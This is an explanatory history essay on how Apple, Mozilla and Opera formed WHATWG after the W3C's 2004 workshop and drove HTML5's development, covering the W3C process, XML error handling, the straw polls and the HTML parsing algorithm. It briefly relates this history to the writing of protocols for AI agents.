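# How browser makers took over the HTML standard from the W3C, and what it implies for standards for AI agents

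## HTML, web browsers and the W3C before 2004

HTML is the language of web pages. In June 2004, participants at a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's official standards body, voted against developing it further. People from the browser makers Apple, Mozilla and Opera then set up their own group, WHATWG, to continue the work. In 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version of HTML, in a deal it announced as a plan to "work together to advance the open Web platform". This history is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as using software or dealing with other agents. The companies that build agent software have also written many of the rules for it, including agent protocols, which are shared rules for how agents exchange messages with tools, users or other agents. For example, MCP came from Anthropic and A2A from Google.

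An HTML file is ordinary text with tags in angle brackets. The tag `<p>` opens a paragraph and `</p>` closes it, while `<em>` marks emphasis, which browsers usually show in italics. A browser's engine turns this file into a working page. It reads the tags, builds a tree of nested objects (the page contains the paragraph, and the paragraph contains the emphasised word) and draws the result on the screen. Many pages also carry scripts, which are small programs that run inside the browser. A script reads and changes the tree through an interface called the Document Object Model, or DOM. When a new message appears in a webmail inbox without the page reloading, a script has added it through the DOM. The W3C also set the standard for this interface. Its publication list gives 7 April 2004 as the date of one part, DOM Level 3 Core, two months before WHATWG existed.

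An implementer is an organisation that builds the software a standard describes. The most important implementers of HTML are the few that have their own browser engine. In 2004 these were mainly Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Apple. Mozilla's Gecko and Apple's WebKit are still in use, and Google later derived its Blink engine from WebKit.

From early on, HTML was partly a formal standard, endorsed by a standards body, and partly a de facto standard, followed because everyone already used it. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the language in 1990, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force finished HTML 2.0 in 1995, and the W3C took over in 1996. Meanwhile Netscape and Microsoft, then the leading browser makers, kept adding tags of their own. An ambitious draft, HTML 3.0, lapsed in 1995 after browser makers had each implemented different parts of it. The W3C's first HTML standard, HTML 3.2,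 came out in January 1997, seven years before WHATWG was founded, and largely described what the two companies' browsers already did. It adopted most of Netscape's visual tags, but left out Netscape's blinking text and Microsoft's scrolling text because the two companies had agreed to drop them.

In a 2004 slide, the W3C's Italian office said that the W3C "is not a standard organization" and described its finished specifications as "de facto standards not deriving from dominant position in the market". On this view, expert agreement and working software would bring a specification into general use without relying on any one company's market power.

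### How the W3C makes a standard

Berners-Lee founded the W3C in 1994 as a membership body. In 2004 it was not a legal entity, and three research institutions (MIT, Keio University in Japan and the European consortium ERCIM) signed contracts for it. Any organisation could join for a fee, and each member named one representative to an Advisory Committee. The W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Process Document* (2004) set out the rules in force when WHATWG began. Working groups of members' representatives, invited outside experts and W3C staff did the technical work. Berners-Lee was the Director, the W3C's lead technical architect. He appointed the groups' chairs, judged whether the W3C as a whole had reached consensus, and decided whether a specification could advance.

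A specification had five steps to climb:

1. First Public Working Draft. The group published an early text to attract reviewers. The text could be unstable, and the group did not have to agree on it.
2. Last Call. The group believed it had met its own requirements and asked everyone, inside the W3C and out, for comments, normally for at least three weeks.
3. Call for Implementations. The W3C regarded the text as stable and invited companies to build it. The Director could let a group skip this step if working software already existed.
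4. Proposed Recommendation. The group had to show that somebody had implemented each feature, and preferably that two implementations of it worked together. The Advisory Committee then had at least four weeks to review the text.
5. Recommendation. If support was significant, the Director published the specification as a Recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard that it has formally endorsed.

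Most substantive changes after Last Call sent the text back to the draft stage, so the process could take years. In August 2025 the W3C (2025) shortened it slightly by removing the Proposed Recommendation step and holding the members' review earlier.

Groups were supposed to decide by consensus, which the W3C defined as substantial support with nobody objecting. A vote was a last resort, and each organisation had at most one, so Microsoft's vote counted no more than a university's. A participant who could not accept a decision could lodge a formal objection. If the objector gave technical arguments and proposed a change that would settle the matter, the chair had to report the objection to the Director the next time the group asked to advance the document. Objectors could not veto a decision, and the group was supposed to move on once the chair judged that it had given them a fair hearing.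 But any W3C decision, however broad its support, was open to an objection that went to the Director, as the W3C noted years later when it was looking for a way to work without a Director. A W3C Council that includes members of the elected W3C Advisory Board now hears these objections.

The patent rules were a large part of what the W3C had to offer. Someone who owns a patent on a technique that a standard requires can demand payment from everyone who follows the standard. The W3C's patent policy, in force from February 2004, aimed to let anyone implement a Recommendation without paying royalties (W3C, 2004). According to the W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Approves Patent Policy*, everyone who took part in developing a Recommendation had to license, free of charge, any patents that would otherwise block others from implementing it. Participants could exclude particular patents, but had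 to name them soon after the first public draft. Only participants in a working group made these promises, as is still the case under the W3C's current policy, so a specification that browser makers wrote outside the W3C would come with none.

Members had agreed to follow the W3C's procedures, and the Director could discipline a member that kept breaking them, but the procedures did not require a company to support any Recommendation in its browser. The W3C did not claim the power to require this. In the notice at the head of the third edition of XML 1.0, a Recommendation from February 2004, the W3C (2004) defined its role as "to draw attention to the specification and to promote its widespread deployment".

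### Why the W3C left HTML for XML

The W3C finished HTML 4.0 in December 1997. In May 1998 it gathered 68 website designers, toolmakers and others near San Francisco to discuss what should come next. According to W3C's *Shaping the Future of HTML* (1998), those present agreed that HTML 4.0 would be difficult to extend and just as difficult to convert to XML. They proposed "a fresh start", a new generation of HTML made from a suite of XML tag-sets. The W3C had settled on this course by the time it finished a corrected version of HTML 4.0, called 4.01, in 1999.

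XML, the Extensible Markup Language, is a set of rules for making markup languages. A chemist or a bank can invent tags, and any XML software can read the resulting files if they follow a few strict syntax rules. The W3C had published XML three months before the workshop. *The Future of HTML*, an IBM paper discussed there, proposed that the remaining life of HTML as people knew it should be "Nasty, Brutish, and Short". It recommended declaring victory on HTML 4.0, labelling it a "legacy" format and ceasing to improve it.

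Daniel Austin of the online publisher CNET argued in 1998 that a page could look remarkably different in two browsers on the same kind of computer, and that much of the HTML on the web was of very low quality. The W3C put part of the blame on browser makers, and its *What is XHTML?* (2002) attributed compatibility problems between platforms to the "rapid invention of new elements" in the 1990s. Participants at the workshop were also thinking of phones and other small devices, and wanted a language divided into modules so that a device could support only what it needed.

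The resulting plan included XHTML 1.0, a version of HTML 4 rewritten to obey XML's rules, which the W3C made a Recommendation in January 2000. The W3C also developed other XML languages, including SVG for drawings that scale to any size, XForms for forms that visitors fill in, and MathML for mathematics. Specialists in each field would design their own tags, and authors would mix the languages in one document, labelling each tag to show which language it came from. In its announcement, the W3C described XHTML 1.0 as the bridge to a future web written in XML, Information Today reported in *World Wide Web Consortium Issues XHTML 1.0 as a Recommendation* (2000).

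XHTML 1.0 could still work in older browsers if page authors took some care. But the workshop had not required later versions to be strictly compatible, and the later handbook HTML5 for Web Designers recounts that XHTML 2, which the W3C went on to draft, was not going to be compatible with existing pages. The W3C expected new features to give people "compelling reasons for upgrading", and expected the makers of new tools to save effort by ignoring old content. Browser makers could not ignore it, because their customers would go on visiting millions of old HTML pages. They would have to support XHTML 2 as well as HTML, and would save no effort until the old pages disappeared.

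The W3C gave its clearest answer to this after the split, in a 2006 talk called *Requirements, requirements, requirements*. The talk described browser manufacturers as one of many communities with a stake in HTML, alongside people concerned with accessibility, the world's languages and devices other than desktop computers. According to the talk, a design that left out any of these communities' requirements would end as "`<blink>` writ large", a reference to Netscape's blinking text. It also acknowledged "disaffection" with XML in parts of the community, and gave as an example a browser manufacturer's remark that "No one wants XML Schemas".

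### What happens to a page with one error

XML's strictness is easiest to see in a single line. The W3C's *Differences with HTML 4* (2002) gives this as an example of what an XHTML author must not write:

```
<p>here is an emphasized <em>paragraph.</p></em>
```

The last two tags are in the wrong order, so the paragraph closes while the emphasis inside it is still open. This was also an error under HTML 4's rules, but it was "widely tolerated in existing browsers". A browser that reads the line as HTML shows the sentence with its last word in italics and displays no error message.

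An XML parser, the program that reads XML files, keeps track of which tags are open. If it reads `<p>`, then `<em>`, then `</p>`, the tags don't match, because `<em>` opened last and must be closed first. The W3C's XML 1.0 standard calls this a fatal error, which the parser must report. The parser may then look for further errors and pass on the raw text to help someone correct them, but it must not repair the markup and continue processing the document normally. Visitors typically saw an error message instead of the page. On a page assembled from articles, advertisements and readers' comments, one stray tag in a comment could cause this.

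XML's strictness about errors had a serious argument in its favor. HTML 4 did not specify how a browser should repair a faulty page, so each browser maker devised its own repairs, which is one reason the same page could look different in different browsers. Under XML's rule, browsers do not repair faulty pages, so they cannot differ in how they do it, and an author who tests a page sees the mistake at once. But when an error appears after testing, the rule harms visitors, who are the people least able to correct it.

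In practice few visitors encountered the strict rules, because these applied only to files labelled as XML. A web server sends each file with a label for its type. According to WHATWG's *HTML vs XHTML*, a page sent as `text/html` counts as HTML, and one sent under an XML type such as `application/xhtml+xml` counts as XHTML. By 2004 most browsers could handle XHTML, but Internet Explorer could not, according to the website The History of the Web. Developers could write XHTML and send it with the HTML label, and browsers then tolerated errors in it as they did in any other HTML page. Developers who used the XML label lost Internet Explorer's users. Microsoft was a W3C member, and its employee Jean Paoli was one of the three original editors named on the W3C's XML specification, but neither role obliged the company to support XHTML in its browser.

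### Browser shares in 2004

How much that omission mattered depended on how many people used Internet Explorer. On 28 May 2004, a week before WHATWG was founded, the Amsterdam analytics firm OneStat.com reported that the browser had a 93.9 percent share of global usage (*Microsoft's Internet Explorer global usage share is 93.9 percent according to OneStat.com*, 2004).

| Browser | Maker | Share of visitors |
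|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Microsoft | 93.9% |
| Mozilla | Mozilla | 2.1% |
| Opera 7 | Opera | 1.02% |
| Safari | Apple | 0.71% |

OneStat.com counted only visitors to sites that used its service, about two million a day from 100 countries, so the decimals in its figures are not very reliable. Internet Explorer's lead was too large for this to matter. A second firm, WebSideStory, measured the browser's share among American users on 4 June. Daily Research News Online printed a table giving the share as 95.48 per cent, while eWeek's *Internet Explorer Dips in Popularity* gave it as 95.73 per cent.

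The browsers of WHATWG's three founders thus accounted for less than 4 per cent of the world's web use. The founders could use their own engines to build and try out whatever they specified, but even if all three added a new feature on the same day, a website that relied on it would still fail for more than nine visitors in ten. Microsoft could keep both XHTML and WHATWG's new features from becoming usable on the open web by not building them.

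Internet Explorer's share was just beginning to fall in 2004. WebSideStory's analyst told eWeek that summer that the firm had recorded a fall in the browser's use for the first time. Mozilla released version 1.0 of its new browser, Firefox, on 9 November. That month, 88.9 per cent of visitors used Internet Explorer and 7.4 per cent used Mozilla's browsers, according to OneStat.com figures in eWeek's *Another Survey Says Mozilla Up, IE Down*.

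## The June 2004 vote and the founding of WHATWG

The workshop took place on 1 and 2 June 2004 at Adobe's offices in San Jose, California. It covered web applications, such as online shops, calendars and games that run in a browser, and compound documents, which mix several XML languages in one page. Non-members of the W3C could attend. According to the W3C's announcement (2004), everyone had to submit a position paper first, and no organisation could send more than three people.

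The W3C received 43 papers. The list in *The W3C Workshop on Web Applications and Compound Documents* (Jackson, 2004) includes phone makers and operators (Nokia, Sony Ericsson, Vodafone), large software companies (IBM, SAP, Sun) and several small firms that built products on SVG or XForms. Microsoft sent two papers, Mozilla and Opera sent one jointly, and Apple sent none.

### What Mozilla and Opera proposed

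In their paper, Mozilla and Opera argued that existing technologies had served web applications badly, and that there was "a rising threat of single-vendor solutions". They wanted browsers to ship a first version of a jointly written alternative before the end of the year. They feared Microsoft most. Its next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn, was to include a new presentation system called Avalon, with its own markup language, XAML. Ian Hickson of Opera, who co-wrote the paper, predicted that without an open alternative, Avalon and Microsoft's .NET framework would be the de facto standard for web applications in ten years, according to the internetnews.com article *Mozilla, Opera Join Forces For New W3C Proposal*.

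Alex Hopmann of Microsoft explained XAML at the workshop. A XAML file describes a tree of .NET objects, so a button tag creates a button, and a programmer who writes a new kind of object gets a matching tag. Developers could deliver XAML applications over a network, as they did web pages, and with much better graphics than web pages had, but the applications would run only on Windows. According to the draft minutes from the W3C (2004), Håkon Wium Lie of Opera asked when Microsoft would submit XAML to the W3C, and Hopmann answered that it had no plan to, because XAML was a language for Windows.

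The joint paper contained seven principles, which O'Reilly reprints in a later handbook on HTML5:

1. Backward compatibility. New features should build on HTML, CSS, the DOM and JavaScript, which authors already know, and the basic ones should be possible in Internet Explorer 6 without a binary plug-in.
2. Well-defined error handling. Browser makers should not have to invent their own repairs for faulty pages or work out each other's by experiment.
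3. No exposure of users to authors' errors. Browsers should recover gracefully, as they do with CSS, and not fail as they do with XML.
4. Practical use. Every feature needs a real use case.
5. Scripting is here to stay, though authors should use markup where it is more convenient.
6. No device-specific profiles. Authors should find the same features in the desktop and mobile versions of a browser.
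7. An open process, with public mailing lists, archives and drafts.

The first principle was a way around Internet Explorer's dominance. A few days after the workshop, in a public reply to the W3C's Chris Lilley, Hickson (2004) gave the example of a form field written `<input type="time">`. A browser that supports the new type shows a control for choosing a time. An older browser ignores the unknown type and shows an ordinary text box, in which the visitor can still type "10:30". A website could therefore use the feature at once. Hickson wrote that with XForms, visitors with an older browser would see nothing, or perhaps a caption with no field beside it.

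For features without such a convenient fallback, authors could use scripts to imitate the missing feature in Internet Explorer. Hickson pointed to a script by the developer Dean Edwards that already made Internet Explorer 6 handle more of CSS, but T.V. Raman of IBM said that it broke quickly because it had not been properly tested.

The second and third principles concerned pages like the earlier example with its tags in the wrong order. Mozilla and Opera wanted the specification to prescribe the repair, so that every browser would build the same tree from the same faulty page. Browsers would then agree, as they did under XML's rules, but without showing visitors an error message. This would be laborious, because somebody would have to write down what a browser should do with every possible mistake. Hickson thought this was the central problem. In his view, nobody had ever written a web specification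 in enough detail, and Opera and Mozilla wanted to do so.

### The case for new formats

The desktop browser mattered less to the customers of many other participants. Peter Stark of Sony Ericsson said its phones used XHTML in the browser, SVG for simple animations and SMIL, a W3C language for timed multimedia, in picture messages. Each ran in a separate program. He wanted the W3C to define a profile, a fixed selection of features from all three that phone makers would agree to support. Otherwise each manufacturer would choose its own, and content written for one phone would fail on another. Lilley added that people replaced their phones quickly. In the final session, he said an experimental W3C browser might get 50 users worldwide, whereas 500 million phones offered a real chance to test new formats (W3C chat log, 2004).

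Supporters of XForms pointed out that it separates a form's data and rules from its appearance and expresses many of the rules in markup instead of a program. Raman gave the example of a tax form, where an expert in tax law could maintain rules written as markup but not rules written in program code. John Boyer of PureEdge, which sold XForms software, described a trial for Nike. He said the in-house team wanted a month just to find out how to build an application with HTML, JavaScript and Java, while PureEdge delivered a demonstration the same day. Boyer was describing his own company's product, but nobody at the workshop disputed that complicated forms were painful to write in HTML.

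Matt May, who worked on accessibility at the W3C and had earlier built online grocery sites, opened his talk by confessing that he had broken the web. He said scripts offered so many ways to do the same thing that the software blind people use could not determine what a page was doing. A developer from Ideaburst, a firm that built applications in SVG, showed a ticket shop with a stadium map. The SVG map and the HTML form around it had no standard way to communicate, and the combination worked only on Windows.

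Some people thought the Mozilla and Opera plan was timid. When Lie showed a version of the game Lemmings written in HTML and JavaScript, Mark Birbeck, an XForms developer, replied that it was not interesting to see what was already possible. Lilley called it "incredibly shortsighted" to plan around the current browser when Microsoft was about to ship Longhorn. Raman thought the web had stagnated because everyone had concentrated on browsers, and said, "Don't let the browser do the leading, let the W3C." According to minutes quoted in *Why not HTML?* (2007), he called it appalling on the second day that people were reopening a question they had settled six years earlier, when they declared HTML dead.

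The Mozilla participants came away angry. Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript, attended the second day and thought the new formats served closed markets, in which one company paid the authors and chose the software, so it mattered little whether two programs treated a file the same way. As evidence, he pointed out in *The non-world non-wide non-web* that SVG had only a few hundred tests, far too few to show that implementations agreed, and that Adobe's plug-in often failed the tests Hickson wrote. He dismissed a web built from XHTML, SVG, SMIL and XForms as "a dream". His colleague David Baron made a similar complaint, but thought XHTML might have succeeded if the W3C had provided an easier way to move old pages to it.

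Hickson noticed that some of the same people who thought the browser was dead contradicted themselves by complaining that Mozilla, Opera and Safari were crippling XForms and SVG by not supporting them. If a format needs the browser makers' support to succeed, their opinion of it matters however many other members want it. Birbeck, posting on the news site Slashdot as markbirbeck (2004), admitted that he had called the browser dead but did not recall anyone else doing so. He explained that he wanted a better environment for building applications.

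I think much of the disagreement came down to who could order a change.

Operators such as Vodafone and NTT DoCoMo could tell their suppliers which formats to put in next year's phones, but nobody could do this for desktop browsers. Microsoft came closest, and when someone asked Microsoft's Hopmann about support for XHTML and SVG, he had nothing to announce.

### The straw polls

In the last session Dean Jackson, the W3C employee who had organised the workshop, put two proposals to a show of opinion, and Hickson put a third. The W3C published these results:

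| Should the W3C... | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| develop a specification combining profiles of XHTML, SVG, CSS, SMIL and XForms, mainly for mobile devices? | 19 | 0 |
| start that work as soon as possible? | 21 | 0 |
| charter a group to study use cases for web applications and draw up a roadmap? | 23 | 2 |
| start that work as soon as possible? | 23 | 2 |
| extend HTML and CSS with new markup features, and the DOM with new programming features, for medium-level web applications? | 8 | 11 |
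| extend only HTML and CSS in this way? | 8 | 14 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Hickson's full proposal, including the DOM, lost 8 to 11. The version without the DOM lost 8 to 14, and the W3C did not record why three more people voted against it. Many later accounts give only the second result. The W3C page *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* combines the wording of the first question with the count from the second.

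The polls were not binding. About 60 people attended the workshop, and Baron (2004) counted about 46 in the room at the end, so fewer than half of those present voted on either version of Hickson's proposal. Some of the voters may not have belonged to the W3C. The W3C's membership never voted to abandon HTML, but the W3C did act on the result, announcing that it did not intend to put resources into extending HTML and CSS for web applications beyond what its existing groups were already doing.

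Baron also objected to the way Jackson ran the polls, and the draft minutes he quoted support him on one point. The 19 to 0 vote was on whether the W3C should make a profile if there was to be one. Nobody asked whether there should be a profile, but the W3C's summary reported unanimous support for developing one. Baron, who opposed profiles, had not voted, and he complained that the workshop then ended half an hour early with little time to discuss the results. The developer Gregorio (2004), in *3270 Redux*, went further and called the outcome "completely predictable" from the questions the W3C had set in advance, one of which was about predefined combinations of XML formats.

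These complaints cast more doubt on the mobile result than on the HTML one. Hickson had proposed the HTML question himself, and he accepted that there was little consensus for his plan. He explained that all the browser makers present favoured some variant of it, but the other members easily outnumbered them. This only partly describes Microsoft's position. Its representative Tantek Çelik wanted the W3C to fix HTML 4 and XHTML 1 before working on XHTML 2. But Hopmann had told the workshop that standards for programming interfaces and object models would not succeed, and new programming features for the DOM were half of what Hickson was asking for.

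### A working group outside the W3C

On 4 June, two days after the workshop ended, Hickson announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004) described a "loose, unofficial, and open collaboration of Web browser manufacturers and interested parties". The group would write specifications based on HTML and intended to submit the results to a standards organisation, which could then use them to extend HTML formally. The founders therefore did not present WHATWG as a permanent rival to the W3C.

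The project also began before the vote. Opera had drafted its extensions to HTML forms by September 2003, according to Cover Pages (2004), and the founding notice mentioned several months of work by private e-mail. Losing the poll only determined where Mozilla and Opera would extend HTML. After the workshop, Hickson had wondered aloud whether they should "do our own thing" in public and submit it once they had working software, and they more or less did so.

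Anyone could join the new mailing list, read its archive and comment on the drafts, but new members had to be invited by existing ones. By 7 July there were eight members: Hickson and Lie from Opera; Eich, Baron and Johnny Stenback from Mozilla; Dave Hyatt and Maciej Stachowiak from Apple; and Edwards, the author of the Internet Explorer script. Hickson compared the members to the W3C's Director, but they left nearly everything to him as editor. When they later invited a ninth member, Hickson wrote in *Administrivia* that the invitation was the only thing they had done in two years.

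Hickson read the comments on the list, looked for consensus and decided what to change in the drafts. The group's purpose was not open to the same discussion. Jim Ley, an independent developer who had also sent a paper to the workshop, asked where the list had agreed to the principles in the Mozilla and Opera paper. Hickson (2004) replied, "Nowhere". He said that the paper and the charter were the basis for the work, and that comments were highly unlikely to change either. He added that people who did not want to extend HTML would never be satisfied with WHATWG. When Ley asked how the members had reached their own consensus, Hickson (2004) recalled in *Suggested changes to Web Forms 2.0, 2004-07-01 working* that they had done so over a beer in a San Jose bar.

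This had some merit, because a group that has to reargue its purpose with every newcomer will not finish much, and the W3C's workshop had just shown how little its members agreed on. But a critic had less recourse at WHATWG than at the W3C. A W3C participant could take a formal objection to the Director, while Ley had to persuade Hickson or the members who had chosen WHATWG's direction. He also complained, in *Is this introducing incompatibilities with future W3C work* (2004), that the group had given no information about patents. WHATWG's members had made no patent promise like the one the W3C required of its participants.

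Lilley, at the W3C, dismissed the founders as a few disgruntled people who wanted to bring back the browser wars. Hickson answered that he did not remember browser makers writing specifications together in the 1990s. The group's first full draft, Web Forms 2.0, came out on 27 June. It added fields for specific kinds of data, such as dates, checks that a browser could make before sending a form, and sections that a visitor could repeat. Hickson's plan in *Is this introducing incompatibilities with future W3C work* was to revise the draft, write tests, build trial versions, use the results to correct the text, and submit it to a standards organisation. He gave no date for this except "When it's ready."

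The W3C moved more slowly on its own proposals. Jackson (2004) reported on 21 July that members were commenting on a draft charter for new work on web applications and combined documents. The web applications group would start with requirements and use cases, on the ground that the subject was important enough to deserve careful thought.

### Apple's part and Microsoft's absence

Apple's role is harder to determine than Mozilla's or Opera's, because Apple neither signed the joint paper nor sent one of its own. But the founding notice listed Safari among the browsers the group was writing for, and Hyatt and Stachowiak were among the seven original members (Edwards joined later in June). They took part as individuals, and it is not clear how far Apple was committed as a company.

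Apple was building new features before they were standardized. In late June, Steve Jobs demonstrated a new version of Safari that used an `<input type="range">` control from Web Forms 2.0 as a slider for adjusting how news items appeared. Hickson called this the specification's first public demonstration, in a post quoted by Gruber (2004). Apple was also adding features that were in no WHATWG draft. The best known is `<canvas>`, an area of the page where a script can draw. Apple built it for Dashboard, its system of small desktop programs.

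The Web Standards Project (2004), a campaign group of web developers, reported that Apple's additions had alarmed people who remembered the 1990s. Tim Bray, one of the editors of XML, asked how they differed from what Netscape and Microsoft had done to each other in 1996. The journalist Udell (2004) thought the difference was WHATWG, since Hyatt had said Apple was designing its additions to work in other browsers and had linked to WHATWG's site.

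The history of `<canvas>` that summer supports both of them. Apple built it and showed it to developers before the WHATWG list had discussed it. Hyatt offered to discuss it in an open forum and pointed to the source code, which Apple had released. By 20 August Hickson, who worked for a competitor, had written a first specification. Hyatt (2004) apologised to the list that day for not sending a proposal himself, saying he had been trying without success to get Apple's permission to post its documentation. Apple had extended HTML on its own, much as Netscape used to, but this time its rivals could read the code and publicly document how the feature worked.

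Microsoft had taken part in the workshop but was not a founder of WHATWG, and the founding notice did not list Internet Explorer among the browsers the group was writing for. In January 2007 Chris Wilson, who worked on Internet Explorer, wrote in Microsoft's *You, me and the W3C (aka Reinventing HTML)* (2007) that WHATWG had invited him to join more than a year earlier. In the same post he defended the W3C's patent policy and said that people who helped design a specification should also commit their patents to it.

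In 2004 the founders were not relying on Microsoft. Hopmann had told the workshop that the Internet Explorer team was busy with security and that Microsoft had no plans to replace the browser's engine. In August Hickson told the WHATWG list he saw no evidence that Microsoft would improve its standards support in any relevant way in the next five years. Without that stagnation, he wrote, the group would hardly have needed to worry about backward compatibility.

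## How the browser makers' draft became the W3C's HTML5, 2004 to 2010

The browsers made by WHATWG's founders together accounted for less than 4 per cent of the world's web use in 2004. By the end of 2009 the W3C had adopted the founders' draft as the basis of its next version of HTML and was closing the group that worked on XHTML 2. The founders gained some users over those years, but *About the HTMLWG*, a blog post by a WHATWG participant writing as Lachy (2007), still described Internet Explorer's share as a near-monopoly. Their influence came from a draft that solved problems every browser maker had, and from the help of a Microsoft employee who also thought the W3C was on the wrong track.

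The draft began as two documents. Web Forms 2.0, the smaller one, grew out of a dispute over XForms in 2003. Browser makers doubted XForms would catch on unless it became part of HTML, so they added some of its ideas to HTML 4 to show that this was possible. Hickson recalled in a 2009 interview with Opera's Bruce Lawson that they first called the result "XForms Basic". An author could write `<input type="number" min="1" max="12">` and the browser would check that the visitor had entered a number in that range. According to Cafe con Leche's *Web Forms 2.0*, an author could also give a pattern the text had to match. Sites already made such checks, but each had to write its own script.

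Web Applications 1.0 was much larger. It came to include `<canvas>`, elements for video and audio, and ways to use a web application offline. But Hickson told Lawson that most of the work was describing what browsers already did. He tested the browsers, wrote down the results and repeated this until he had covered every case he could find. The W3C had described HTML's tags in one specification and the DOM in another, and neither covered some behaviour that involved both, such as what should happen when a script turns a text box into a checkbox while the page is open.

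WHATWG had not planned to go into this much detail, although the 2004 paper had called for well-defined error handling. Anne van Kesteren, an early participant, wrote that the group at first planned only simple extensions, such as a form field for dates. It then found that it could not make some changes without first understanding how browsers read HTML (van Kesteren (2010), in *Notes on HTML5 Parser History*).

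### An algorithm for any page

In July 2004 Hickson (2004) argued on a W3C mailing list that the main trouble with badly written pages was that they were ambiguous. When he came to specify the parser, he compared what the four main browsers did with this line, in which the emphasis closes before the paragraph inside it:

```
<em><p>X</em>Y</p>
```

His results, reprinted in Leanpub's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, were as follows.

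| Browser | What it built |
|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 6 | A structure that was not a tree, because the text "Y" belonged both to the paragraph and to the body of the page |
| Opera | A tree with "Y" inside the emphasis, though the browser displayed "Y" without emphasis |
| Safari | A paragraph inside the emphasis, which the browser moved out once it reached `</em>` |
| Mozilla | A paragraph with the emphasis inside it |

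For some orderings of tags, the tree that Mozilla's browser built could also depend on where the network split the page into packets. Henri Sivonen, who later wrote Firefox's HTML5 parser, found that Internet Explorer for the Mac, like the Windows version, turned misnested tags into a structure that wasn't a tree, but the two versions built different structures.

A script that walks through a page by following the links between its objects can run forever if those objects do not form a tree. Hickson therefore wanted the parser to always produce a tree. He also wanted browsers to style the same tree that scripts saw, and to build it the same way regardless of how the network behaved. Only Safari's method met all three requirements, and he called it the least bad of the four. The resulting part of the standard is known as the adoption agency algorithm because it can give an element a new parent.

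Hickson announced the first draft of the parsing rules in February 2006. He had spent most of a month writing it, and the group adjusted it for about a year afterward. He wrote the rules in English, as a list of steps that a programmer could turn into code.

W3C (2010) gives a worked example in which the bold text closes before the italic text inside it:

```
<p>1<b>2<i>3</b>4</i>5</p>
```

As it reads, the parser keeps a list of open elements and a second list of formatting elements, such as bold and italic, that the author has started but not ended.

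1. Up to the "3", nothing is wrong. The paragraph, the bold element and the italic element are open, each inside the one before. The formatting list contains bold and italic.
2. At `</b>`, the parser closes the bold element. The italic element is inside it, so the parser has to close that too. It takes bold off the formatting list but leaves italic there, since the author has not ended it.
3. At the "4", the parser checks the formatting list and finds that italic should still apply, although no italic element is open. It creates a second italic element, directly inside the paragraph, and puts the "4" in it.
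4. At `</i>`, the parser closes the second italic element. The "5" then goes straight into the paragraph.

The result is this tree:

```
p
├── "1"
├── b
│   ├── "2"
│   └── i
│       └── "3"
├── i
│   └── "4"
└── "5"
```

The visitor sees a bold 2, a 3 that is both bold and italic, and an italic 4, which is almost certainly what the author meant. An XML parser would have stopped at `</b>`. The HTML parser did not have to move anything in this example, but it does if the author opens a paragraph inside the bold text and closes the bold text before the paragraph. It then moves the paragraph out of the bold element, as Safari did, and puts a new bold element inside the paragraph.

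The faulty line is still an error. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents* requires conformance checkers, which authors use to test their pages, to report at least one error if a page has any. A browser may stop at an error instead of repairing it, as an XML parser must, but if it continues, it has to follow the prescribed steps. The author can therefore learn of the mistake while visitors still get the page.

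### What browser makers gained

Hickson had derived the rules from existing browsers, so a browser that adopted them could still display existing web pages. This compatibility was the main difference from XHTML 2.

Browser makers also no longer had to work out by experiment how their rivals' browsers repaired faulty pages, and then copy them. Apple's Hyatt at first doubted that anyone could describe these repairs accurately. Soon afterwards, van Kesteren recalled, Apple's WebKit developers fixed a bug just by reading the draft. Opera used the draft to fix many more, and sometimes suggested corrections to it. At the end of 2006 James Graham and van Kesteren started a free parser called html5lib, whose test suite other programmers could run against their own parsers.

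Van Kesteren expected the rules to make it cheaper for newcomers to build a browser, and there is now some evidence that he was right. Andreas Kling, who was building a new browser called Ladybird, wrote in 2024 that anyone who followed the parsing rules as written would get a parser that worked on the real web (quoted in Willison 2024). Ladybird reached its first alpha release in November 2026. A parser is only a small part of a browser, but newcomers once could not have built that part from the published standards.

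Browser makers could add HTML5's features one at a time, starting with those their users wanted most, and a site could use a feature early if it had a fallback for other browsers. Hickson told Lawson in 2009 that most browsers were already adding `<canvas>` and video, while other parts of the draft would take longer. He did not expect any browser ever to match HTML5 exactly. The new parser also let authors put SVG drawings and MathML formulas directly into ordinary HTML pages. Supporters of XML had wanted to mix these languages in one document, and authors could now do so without writing the page in XML.

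The parsing rules suited Microsoft least. Chris Wilson of Microsoft wrote in January 2007 that he agreed with WHATWG's goals except for standardised error correction. A great many pages depended on Internet Explorer's own repairs, and he thought it irresponsible to break those pages unnecessarily. He would have accepted a standard that copied Internet Explorer 6 exactly, "no matter how funky it may be", but did not expect WHATWG to write one. Hickson believed that his first draft was closer to Internet Explorer than the other browsers were, but he had ruled out Internet Explorer's non-tree structures, so Microsoft had to change the browser with the most users.

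Wilson preferred that authors opt in to new behaviour, so that old pages would keep the old bugs. Lachy objected that browser makers would have to maintain a growing number of frozen engines, and reported that the three other major makers opposed the idea. Microsoft eventually adopted the parser despite the dispute. According to Leanpub, Firefox shipped a conforming parser in March 2011 and Safari in July, followed by Opera and Internet Explorer 10 in 2012.

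### The W3C returns to HTML

By 2006 relations between the browser makers and the W3C were poor. In August, Apple's Stachowiak suggested on a W3C mailing list about SVG that browser makers should stop taking part and work out among themselves what to implement. Earlier, in the spring, Microsoft's Wilson had by his own account told W3C staff that all the browser makers were upset and thought the HTML group was "on the wrong track entirely". His account is the only evidence for this conversation, but the conversation would help to explain why the W3C acted when it did. The browsers made by Mozilla, Opera and Apple had few users, but once Microsoft's representative complained too, the W3C had no major browser maker left to implement XHTML 2.

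On 27 October 2006 Berners-Lee published a post called "Reinventing HTML", which O'Reilly quotes. He wrote that it was "necessary to evolve HTML incrementally", and that the attempt to get the world to switch to XML all at once had not worked. He thought most web authors had stayed with HTML largely because browsers did not complain about their pages. He announced a completely new HTML group, with a new chair, which would improve HTML and XHTML together and extend HTML's forms using ideas from Web Forms 2.0.

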